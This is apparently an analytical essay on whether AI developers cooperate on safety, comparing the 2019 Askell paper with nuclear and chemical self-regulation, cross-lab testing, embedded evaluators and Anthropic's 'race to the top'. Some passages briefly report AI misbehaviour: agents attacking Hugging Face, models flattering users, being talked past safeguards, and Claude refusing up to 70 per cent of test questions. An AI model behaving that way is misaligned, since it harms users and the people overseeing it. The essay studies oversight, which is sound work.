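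Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, binding commitments, liability or a coordinated slowdown to the game. An experimenter could then test the 2019 argument more directly, for instance by letting only some pairs see each other's moves.

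## What safety cooperation achieved in nuclear power, chemicals and other industries

Companies in other industries have tried to cooperate on safety while answering to regulators and customers, which the players in those experiments did not have. Askell and colleagues cite self-regulation in nuclear power and chemicals, and OpenAI's blog post adds lead-free solder and USB connectors. Of these examples, nuclear power is the most encouraging and chemicals has the best data.

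### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. America's nuclear utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at their own plants. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that the utilities backed INPO because they recognised that each utility's actions affect all the others. The NRC calls the arrangement unusual because the utilities oversee INPO but have given it the authority to press individual members to change.

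INPO's main tool is comparison. It collects data on everything from the performance of single components to the number of events at a plant, according to INPO's Jeff Place in the American Nuclear Society interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). A station with three reactors can compare them with one another, and its head office can compare its plants with the rest of the industry. INPO's peer reviews also measure a plant against objectives the utilities helped write. If a review or the monitoring data show a large enough gap, the plant gets a written "area for improvement".

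A utility that ignored INPO would also risk action by the government regulator, the NRC. According to King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of these cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who wrote the standard study of INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO and the NRC still work closely together, and jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) for an international safety review.

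Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. E&E News, in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, noted that the United States hasn't had a nuclear accident since 1979. But serious accidents were rare before INPO too, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so we can't tell from the clean record how much INPO contributed. Researchers also can't compare members with non-members, because every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that this difficulty is common in concentrated industries, where nearly all firms join a scheme at once. Davis and Wolfram (2012), one of the two studies that Askell and colleagues cite for INPO, examines how deregulation and consolidation affected the plants' efficiency, not whether INPO made them safer.

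A bigger problem with INPO as a model for AI is that government regulation limited competition between the utilities, as King and Lenox note, drawing on Rees. Most utilities sold electricity in their own territory at prices that a state commission approved, so one that skimped on maintenance couldn't use the savings to take its neighbour's customers. In terms of the 2019 payoff matrix, the utilities already had little to gain from defecting against a careful rival (*c*). INPO shows that companies can cooperate on safety when they barely compete, but Askell and colleagues were worried about companies that are racing each other.

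Reactor start-ups may test the arrangement. E&E News reported that several were balking at joining INPO, and a consultant told the publication that INPO's oversight goes well beyond the NRC's. The start-ups may have less reason than the old utilities to accept that oversight, because they weren't running plants in 1979 and are competing with each other to build the first of a new generation of reactors.

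### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry's turning point was the 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990, and industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, launched a safety programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

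The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 recommended practices between them. The codes described practices but did not specify the results companies had to achieve. A member had to work towards "ongoing reduction" of its waste, for example, but chose its own targets, and King and Lenox remark that it could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

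King and Lenox could test the programme because American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. They used reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, which left many non-members for comparison. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size and type.

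The firms that joined were larger and better known than the others, as one would expect of firms with more reputation to lose. Their plants also polluted more than similar plants at other firms. King and Lenox suspected that some firms joined to protect themselves from criticism, because membership made careful and careless firms look alike to outsiders and a company could cite it after an accident.

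Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 the average yearly reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have had more effect on the firms outside it, by drawing attention to them. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that the industry was getting cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

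King and Lenox were more confident that the programme hadn't helped than that it had done harm. When they compared each firm only with its own earlier record, members' slower progress relative to their sector was no longer statistically significant. Few firms had joined or left after 1990, so the test had few changes in membership to draw on. Members might also have appeared to pollute more only because they reported their emissions more carefully.

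Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also objected that firms choose whether to join, and those that do may differ in ways that affect their pollution. If members were the firms that found pollution hardest to cut, the programme would look worse than it was. To get round this, they looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, if political pressure at a plant in New Jersey persuades Dow Chemical to join Responsible Care, Dow's plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. Comparing it with similar non-member plants therefore gives better evidence of what membership does. The method fails if what Dow learns in New Jersey also helps it to clean up in Louisiana, and they used statistical checks to look for this.

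In an early draft, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership didn't reduce pollution relative to a plant's size, and some versions of the analysis showed toxic air pollution 7 to 9 per cent higher at members' plants. Their final estimate, from 3,278 plants, was that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4 per cent a year, so the increase from joining was equal to about four years of that decline.

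The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found the opposite for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* counted accidents that killed at least one worker or put three in hospital. It estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants.

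A likely explanation is that accidents hurt a company more than ordinary emissions do. An explosion injures the company's own staff, stops production and makes the news, so the company gains by learning how others avoid one. Emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If this is right, sharing good practice works where companies already have a strong reason to use it. AI developers might then learn readily from each other how to prevent embarrassing product failures, but much less readily how to prevent harm to strangers.

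### Adding outside auditors

Critics of Responsible Care proposed having outsiders check its members. The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, made independent certification mandatory from 2005. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared emissions from 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on average. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents either.

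The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. Certification requires a company to have a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals but doesn't specify what the goals should be, as Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explained in a draft of the first study. New York's RAISE Act has a similar weakness, because it lets AI developers write the safety framework they must follow. Audits of this kind can still be useful, though. The Responsible Care audits were modelled on the international standard ISO 14001, and two of the more careful studies of that standard found that certified plants cut their pollution more than others did.

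Andrew King later took a more favourable view. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, he reported that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists a 6 per cent fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017 and nearly 1,200 audited plants, but it gives no figures for non-members, which makes the industry's own evidence harder to use.

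### Solder and USB connectors

OpenAI's other two examples involve standards that companies had simple reasons to follow. The European Union wrote and enforced the rule against lead solder, so electronics manufacturers didn't have to trust one another. A laboratory can also find lead in a finished circuit board, but nobody can tell from a finished AI model how many weeks its developer spent testing it. The rule is therefore better evidence about regulation than about voluntary cooperation. Its closest equivalent in AI is the European Commission's new power to restrict access to a model.

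The USB standard needs even less enforcement, because a manufacturer can't hide an incompatible plug from its customers the way an AI developer can hide cuts to its safety testing.

### How AI developers compare

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders". Trade associations are poor enforcers, partly because competition law limits the penalties that rivals can impose on each other. The nuclear industry had such an outsider in the NRC, which knew the technology and could close a plant. The European Commission has somewhat similar powers over AI developers, but they are new and it has barely begun to use them. The United States has no federal regulator with comparable powers over AI models, and the companies' accord with the White House is voluntary.

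Like the nuclear utilities, the leading AI developers are few. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had 27 members when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission described it, and fewer companies than that build the most capable AI models. A small group can watch its members more easily and leaves less room for free riding, which *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists among the main obstacles to self-regulation. AI companies already have joint bodies, but these have far less authority to inspect than INPO has.

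AI companies also partly share a reputation. Most of the public probably couldn't say which company's agents attacked which victim this summer, and the new state laws cover careful and careless developers alike. Companies therefore have a reason to care how their rivals behave, which Askell and colleagues called Shared Downside. But an industry can repair its reputation without becoming safer. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the others after the industry had set up its self-regulatory body, and King reported that Responsible Care raised the companies' share prices by calming public concern. In the same years, members were polluting more than comparable non-members. If AI companies formed a body that reassured the public equally well, each would have less to lose from a rival's carelessness, and so less reason to do anything about it.

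Outsiders also find it harder to see what AI companies are doing. King and Lenox had a decade of compulsory reports on 246 chemicals, and they said that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. There is no comparable record for AI. The incident reports that New York will require from January 2027 are a start, but they will cover failures, not tests that a company skipped.

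The biggest difference between AI and nuclear power is competition. Nuclear utilities had little to gain from beating each other, while a leading AI model has typically held first place for about seven weeks. Responsible Care is a closer precedent because chemical companies compete for customers, but its record on pollution is poorer than the nuclear industry's record on safety.

### What the precedents can show

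INPO shows that an industry can give a private body real authority over its members and sustain it for more than four decades, but one example doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. The choice of examples also matters. OpenAI's blog post lists four encouraging cases and leaves out Responsible Care, which the paper does mention. In *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, from the Tuck School of Business, King cites the financial crisis, which many people have blamed on a failure of self-regulation. He adds that researchers don't know enough about what keeps such schemes going.

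INPO and Responsible Care differ in several ways at once, so comparing them doesn't show which factor matters most. INPO had a strong regulator behind it, but it also had fewer members and much less competition among them. The certification studies come closer to isolating one factor, because the chemical industry added outside auditors to an existing programme. These studies suggest that auditors aren't enough on their own, at least when they check a company's procedures and not its results.

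Both schemes also began after a disaster had frightened the industry into action. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, found that these codes had emerged only in industries that the public and the government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe. Askell and colleagues wanted AI companies to start earlier than that, and the chemical industry's delays support their view. Chemical companies launched Responsible Care five years after the 1984 Bhopal disaster, and they didn't have to let outside auditors in until 2005.

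## How far developers carried out the paper's four proposals

Askell and colleagues wanted AI companies to start cooperating before a disaster, so they proposed four things the companies could begin at once: correcting mistaken beliefs about AI development, working together on shared research problems, letting outsiders see more of what they were doing, and rewarding high safety standards. Askell and colleagues expected each of these to strengthen at least one of the five factors without doing much harm to the others.

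Between 2019 and 2026, the leading companies carried out some version of all four proposals. But the proposals were broad, and it is hard to tell what this work achieved. Unlike the chemical companies that King and Lenox studied, the few companies that build the most capable AI models have mostly joined the same schemes at the same time, which leaves no outsiders to compare them with. The record can therefore show whether companies kept particular promises, but not whether AI would have been more dangerous without these efforts, or whether the companies would have made the same efforts without the 2019 paper.

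### Accurate beliefs

Askell and colleagues thought some people underestimated the risks of AI and others overestimated how much developers' interests conflicted. A company that cares only about its lead sees every gain by a rival as a loss, even when both would benefit from careful development. Correcting such beliefs would mostly build High Trust, because a company that knows its rivals share its worries has reason to expect them to be careful. It would also make companies more aware of what they could gain (Shared Upside) and lose (Shared Downside) together. One example in the paper was the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, whose signatories pledged to avoid an arms race.

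Public statements of shared concern have since become common. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, supported him. These companies can no longer plausibly believe that their rivals are unaware of the danger.

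But a company can believe its rivals are worried and still doubt that they are careful. Agreement about the danger may even make the race worse if each company thinks its own AI would be the safest, as in Tan's model.

Altman soon stressed his differences with Anthropic again, telling Politico in October that the two companies were far apart, according to Reporter.gr's *Άλτμαν (OpenAI) στο POLITICO*. He said the world would have to accept some bad outcomes to get the benefits of AI, though not catastrophic ones such as a serious loss of control. He also rejected the idea that a single San Francisco laboratory should hold the technology and decide who benefits. Anthropic replied that its regulatory proposals covered only the most advanced models. The exchange was mild for business rivals, but Askell and colleagues had warned that needlessly adversarial talk could feed distrust.

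### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI had made a much stronger statement than any of these before the paper came out. In its 2018 Charter, which the paper quotes, it promised to stop competing with any careful, like-minded project that came close to AGI and to help that project instead. OpenAI explained that it feared a race in the late stages of AGI development that left no time for safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

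If rivals believed this promise, a careful company in the lead could take its time at the end of the race, knowing that OpenAI wouldn't try to overtake it. This would count as lower enmity in *Racing to the Precipice* and as Low Exposure for careful rivals in the 2019 paper.

A rival would be unwise to rely on the promise, however, because OpenAI would decide whether the other project shared its values, whether it was careful enough and how close it was to success. OpenAI would also have to accept that the other project was ahead, which is hard to do when the lead changes so often. OpenAI has never announced that it has invoked the promise, and it has competed with Anthropic since Anthropic was founded. That doesn't show that OpenAI broke the promise, since nobody has established that Anthropic or anyone else met the conditions.

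The stop-and-assist promise is missing from the list of principles that Altman published in April 2026, but the new list didn't repeal the Charter. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, therefore probably went too far in concluding that OpenAI would no longer step aside. When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained concessions from it. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that opposed the restructuring, these oblige the company to adopt the Charter as the principles by which it carries out its mission. A table in the group's November update lists the promise as surviving with the rest of the Charter.

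Still, the group evidently wasn't sure that OpenAI meant to keep its promise. In September 2026 the group asked OpenAI to confirm the promise in the company's first annual report on its mission and to explain what it had done to prepare. Altman (2026) offers something weaker in *Our principles*. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. A company can do that without giving up its own attempt to build AGI.

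### Joint research

The second proposal was for companies to pool ideas and resources on shared problems, as long as competition law allowed it. Askell and colleagues suggested common benchmarks, shared datasets for safety research and joint defences against the misuse of AI-generated media. They hoped this would strengthen all five factors. For instance, a shared solution to a safety problem makes it easier to be careful, so a company gains less by neglecting safety (Low Advantage) and loses less if a rival neglects it (Low Exposure). Researchers who work together also learn what the other company is doing, which builds trust (High Trust).

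In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on the safety of the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum has compared testing methods, helped set up a fund for outside safety research, and in 2025 persuaded its members to sign an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. This is close to what Askell and colleagues asked for, though the Forum, unlike INPO, doesn't inspect its members.

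OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as its own models or better. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help with harmful requests. It also found that every model except o3 sometimes flattered users or went along with their delusions. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at putting their developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but could be persuaded to bypass their safeguards more easily than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of questions designed to test whether models invent facts.

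VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic's explanation of why comparing notes helps. Designing tests involves too many choices for one team to explore, so a rival's tests may find what a company's own tests missed. Anthropic also published results that made a competitor look better than itself, which are harder to dismiss as advertising than a statement of principles. But the exercise covered models that were already on sale, and neither company learned from it what the other was building next or how long the other usually spent on testing.

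In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that OpenAI had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks, Kitson reported. Lehane compared this to aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades. He thought collective safety mattered more than waiting for an exemption from competition law. Kitson describes no joint tests or findings, so it is hard to say how far the new work goes beyond earlier cooperation. The companies started it soon after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which suggests that the attack prompted it.

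### Openness, from GPT-2 to system cards

Askell and colleagues wanted companies to publish how they make decisions, explain their choices about what to release, admit visitors and open individual systems to scrutiny. They didn't ask for complete openness, since some information helps attackers or belongs to customers. They wanted openness mainly to build High Trust and thought it would work best if companies increased it gradually.

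OpenAI was already running an experiment of this kind with GPT-2. It released a small version of the model in February 2019 and larger ones in May and August, while sharing the model with a few research partners. It released the full version in November, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse. Askell and colleagues hoped such experiments would make research collaboration less risky for companies.

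Seven years later Altman wrote that the worry about GPT-2 had been "misplaced", but that it had led OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing each new level of capability so that society can adapt to it. This overlaps with staged release, but staged release was a reason to hold back the strongest version until there was some evidence about its effects, while iterative deployment is a reason to put successive versions into use so that people can learn from them.

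Openness builds trust only if outsiders can check what a company tells them. In April 2020 Brundage led a report on this, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, with Askell, Hadfield, Clark and dozens of others. They argued that AI developers should make verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough for others to test against evidence. A statement that a named auditor had examined a model before release would qualify, unlike a promise to take safety seriously. They recommended outside audits, "red teams" that try to make a system misbehave, rewards for people who report flaws, a way to share records of AI incidents, and better measurement of the computing power projects use.

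Some of what the paper proposed became normal practice. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4 in 2023, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Developers also began to publish system cards, documents that describe a new model's risks and how the developer tested it. In its response in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it reported outside testers' findings in these cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant.

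Outside testers also saw the models late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a nearly finished model couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss the dangers of models used inside a company before release, and they reveal little about the company's own monitoring. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, has an interest in recommending more access for testers, but the summer's events support its point.

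The rivals Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already taken a step in this direction in early 2026. They gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and to the raw text of the models' reasoning, as described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. None of the companies had to trust the others with this information, because it went to a third party.

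### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to placing independent evaluators inside the company. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that Altman had promised OpenAI would match this and had said evaluators would have "employee-like access".

Anthropic started first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that a team from METR had begun work. OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Of the four, Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

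| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Tools and systems broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, and others on request |
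| Publishing | No prior approval needed | Two public reports, but findings from staff need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |
| What the company may ask to remove | Customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because it is unfavourable |

The details about METR come from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The details about Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

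Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, welcomed OpenAI's programme but concluded that it didn't meet Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

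The comparison makes Anthropic look slightly better than it should, because METR is the only evaluator with that much access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in Anthropic's lowest access tier, needs the company's permission to publish, according to UA.News. METR is also working at OpenAI, where it will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and can set its own priorities within that run. One evaluator inside both companies could judge them by the same standard, which neither company could credibly do for the other.

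The other OpenAI assessments vary in how much they could reassure a rival. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's safety tests are good enough, and in 2027 it plans to study how the company uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release, Infobae reported. For the 2019 argument, the 2027 study may be the most useful of those planned, because a rival deciding whether to delay its own model needs to know whether OpenAI would delay one too.

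So far there is little sign that openness has built trust between the companies. Two days after OpenAI announced its programme, an interviewer asked Altman whether Anthropic's safety practices were sound. "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing," he replied, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. He spoke on the eve of Anthropic's expected stock market debut and had a competitive reason to raise doubts. But Askell and colleagues had hoped openness would solve the problem he described, that the companies don't know enough about each other's work. The evaluators may still help, since OpenAI's had barely started work.

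### Rewards and penalties

The last proposal was to reward companies for high safety standards and penalise them for low ones. Askell and colleagues listed social incentives such as praise and criticism, economic and legal incentives, and some specific to AI, such as early access to new computing hardware. They thought effective incentives could strengthen all five factors at once. A company might even welcome an incentive that restricted its own behaviour, because rivals would then have more reason to believe its promises.

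OpenAI's structure contains an incentive of that last kind. Its directors may consider only the company's mission, not investors' returns, in safety decisions, and a committee of its non-profit parent can halt a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit that it had formally asked for a delay twice, Not For Private Gain reported. The group also found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff, and Kolter was the only member of the non-profit's board who wasn't also a director of the company. A rival would learn more from these delays if OpenAI explained their causes.

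Blame has had some effect too, though it is hard to separate from the shock of the incidents. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the event where Altman spoke that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work after the Hugging Face attack. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI disputes the allegations. If the suit succeeds, other developers will have a better idea of the consequences of carelessness.

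Government purchasing has at least once worked against a company that held to its own limits. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted use of its AI for military purposes. The administration labelled it a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using Claude, while OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War, Desmarais reported. Some ChatGPT users switched to Claude in protest. Not everyone would call the refusal responsible development, but the paper's definition includes preventing harmful use. Other companies would have learned that restraint can attract customers but can also lose them government business, which a competitor may be ready to take.

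By charging careless developers higher premiums, insurers could make them pay for risk every year instead of only after an accident. In late 2025, however, several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. Such exclusions apply to careful and careless companies alike, so they don't reward companies for being careful.

### Regulatory markets and California's SB 813

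Hadfield and Clark developed a more ambitious incentive in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), which Askell and colleagues mention as a promising experiment. A government would set a required result, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve it. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of checking safety, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the required result. Specialists could then keep up with the technology while officials monitored a few regulators instead of every AI system.

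Companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark relied on the government's checks to prevent this. That could work for car accidents, which happen often enough to count, but it would be much harder for rare catastrophes because a lax regulator could have a clean record for years.

California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, strongly resembles this idea. As Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the bill would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, whereas Hadfield and Clark had wanted to make private regulation compulsory. A certified developer could have used its certificate as a defence if someone sued over harm its AI had caused. Legislators amended the bill before it was signed, so the 2025 version is better evidence of where the idea came from than of what developers must now do.

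The 2025 design would have offered careful companies some Low Exposure, because a certified developer would keep its legal protection even if its rivals cut corners. It would also have weakened the threat of lawsuits, which Askell and colleagues counted among the main reasons for companies to be careful. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the certifiers demand. If they checked only procedures, as the chemical industry's auditors did, the design could reduce developers' legal risk without giving them much more reason to be careful.

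## Anthropic's "race to the top" compared with the 2019 argument

Anthropic built its public strategy on an idea close to the last of the 2019 proposals, that somebody should reward careful companies and penalise careless ones. Its leaders argue that one company can start this alone by adopting a safety practice that its rivals then feel they have to copy. They call this a "race to the top".

### Where the phrase came from

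Anthropic's founders had the idea before they made it a slogan. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said on a Future of Life Institute podcast in March 2022 that she hoped other organisations would adopt and expand on the company's safety work. Anthropic had just released tools and about 15 hours of videos on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, said he was glad to offer something unusual but thought it would be bad if it stayed unusual for long, because the field shouldn't depend on one team.

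A year later, Anthropic warned in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that competitive races could lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy AI. It didn't use the phrase "race to the top" there or explain how it would change its rivals' behavior. Matuschak complained about this gap in *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the document, asking why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work and why its founders, funders and staff would resist their own strong incentives to speed up.

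In the summer of 2023, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann told the journalist Kevin Roose that he hoped for "a safety race" in which each company claimed to have the safest model (Roose 2023, *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*). On 25 July, Dario Amodei told a United States Senate subcommittee that the safety measures in Claude 2 were a contribution towards a "race to the top" on safety. He may have used the phrase before then, but he didn't coin it, as the Obama administration had used it in 2009 as the name of a programme of school grants.

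Amodei later described another kind of race in his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023). He asked Congress to require new models to pass safety tests before release, and hoped companies would then compete to be the first able to deploy more advanced systems safely. The law would pressure companies in this version, much as it does drug companies, so none would have to set an example.

That November he applied the phrase to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), under which the company wouldn't train or release more dangerous models until it had particular safeguards. According to *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he wanted companies and countries to "build off each others' ideas" and governments to turn the best of them into compulsory testing. In City AM's *Anthropic founder calls for a ‘race to the top’ in AI safety*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's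 chief scientist, used the phrase more loosely to mean a race towards "safer AI, more ethical AI".

By 2024 Amodei was emphasising the effect on rivals. He told *TIME*'s Billy Perrigo for *Inside Anthropic*, a profile of the company, that he wanted to move the industry "in a direction where everyone can be the good guy". In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said Anthropic had often led and often caused others to follow, though he added, "Sometimes they do something great and we follow them."

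### How one company's example is supposed to spread

Interpretability is a good example of these steps. Anthropic paid a team to work on it for about four years, and Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that it had no commercial value during that time. Such work can still help a company by attracting researchers who care about safety, drawing press coverage, and leading lawmakers to take its executives more seriously. Roose found that Anthropic's obsession with safety had been good for its image and had strengthened its executives' influence with regulators and lawmakers.

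A rival that wants to hire the same researchers and be heard in Washington then has a reason to start its own interpretability team, and Anthropic makes this easier by publishing its results. Once several companies have such teams, the strategy has succeeded, but Anthropic no longer stands out for having one. It has to find another practice to keep its reputation as the careful company, and the process starts again.

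The first company to adopt a practice need not have invented it. Amodei credited the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, with first suggesting responsible scaling policies. Practices can also spread through joint commitments, with little copying. Anthropic had published early research on red teaming, a practice that then featured prominently in the voluntary commitments seven AI companies made through the White House in July 2023. Companies that sign a commitment together have some reason to expect each other to keep it. This is closer to what Askell and colleagues had in mind than to one company setting an example.

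This makes it hard to tell when the race to the top has worked. In the 2026 essay *Two Anthropics*, the commentator Dubach points out that rivals' similar safety frameworks don't prove that Anthropic caused them, because all the companies were under the same pressure from regulators.

### The payoff matrix with an audience

Amodei explained the problem to Perrigo much as the 2019 paper does. He said the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes responsible ones, and he compared this to a prisoner's dilemma. He wanted to change the ecosystem "so there is no prisoner's dilemma". The earlier example of Alder and Birch shows how that could happen.

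In the starting table, each company does 2 points better by defecting, whatever the other does. Now suppose outsiders are watching, and that when only one company is careful, it gains customers, recruits and goodwill worth 3 points from the other. If both companies behave alike, nothing moves. Alder now does better by cooperating, whatever Birch does. If Birch is careful, Alder gets 6 points for being careful and 5 for cutting corners. If Birch cuts corners, Alder gets 3 points for being careful and 2 for cutting corners.

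| Situation | a | b | c | d | Alder's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting table, no audience | 6 | 0 | 8 | 2 | Defect |
| Audience moves 3 points to the careful company | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 | Cooperate |
| Audience spots the careless company half the time | 6 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 2 | Defect |
| Audience always spots it, but cutting corners alone is worth 2 points more | 6 | 3 | 7 | 2 | The opposite of what Birch does |

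The second row shows Anthropic's argument. Alder doesn't have to sign anything with Birch or even speak to it. If Alder goes first, Birch gets 5 points by staying careless and 6 by following, so it follows. The audience provides two of the five factors, Low Exposure by raising *b* and Low Advantage by cutting *c*. High Trust isn't needed, whereas in the 2019 paper's stag hunts a company cooperates only if it is confident enough that the other will.

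The reward has to be worth more than the 2 points a company saves by cutting corners. If it were worth only 1 point, both companies would still defect. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks the reward is large enough. He told Perrigo that Anthropic's "essential bet" is that "a safer technology makes more money".

Outsiders also have to know which company is careful. With a reward of 3 points, they have to spot a careless company more than two-thirds of the time. If they spot it only half the time, the expected reward falls to 1.5 points and both companies go back to defecting.

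The last row describes a closer race, in which a company that cut corners alone would gain 10 points instead of 8 if there were no audience. The reward is now enough to keep one company careful while its rival is careless, but not enough to make the rival careful too. Alder profits from its reputation and Birch from its speed, so the race to the top does not spread beyond Alder.

### What the 2019 paper already contained

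The 2019 paper already contained most of these parts. Askell and colleagues wrote that customers often pay more for safe products, which they counted as Shared Upside and Low Exposure, and less for unsafe ones, which they counted as Low Advantage and Shared Downside. They also discussed praise, criticism and upward spirals of trust.

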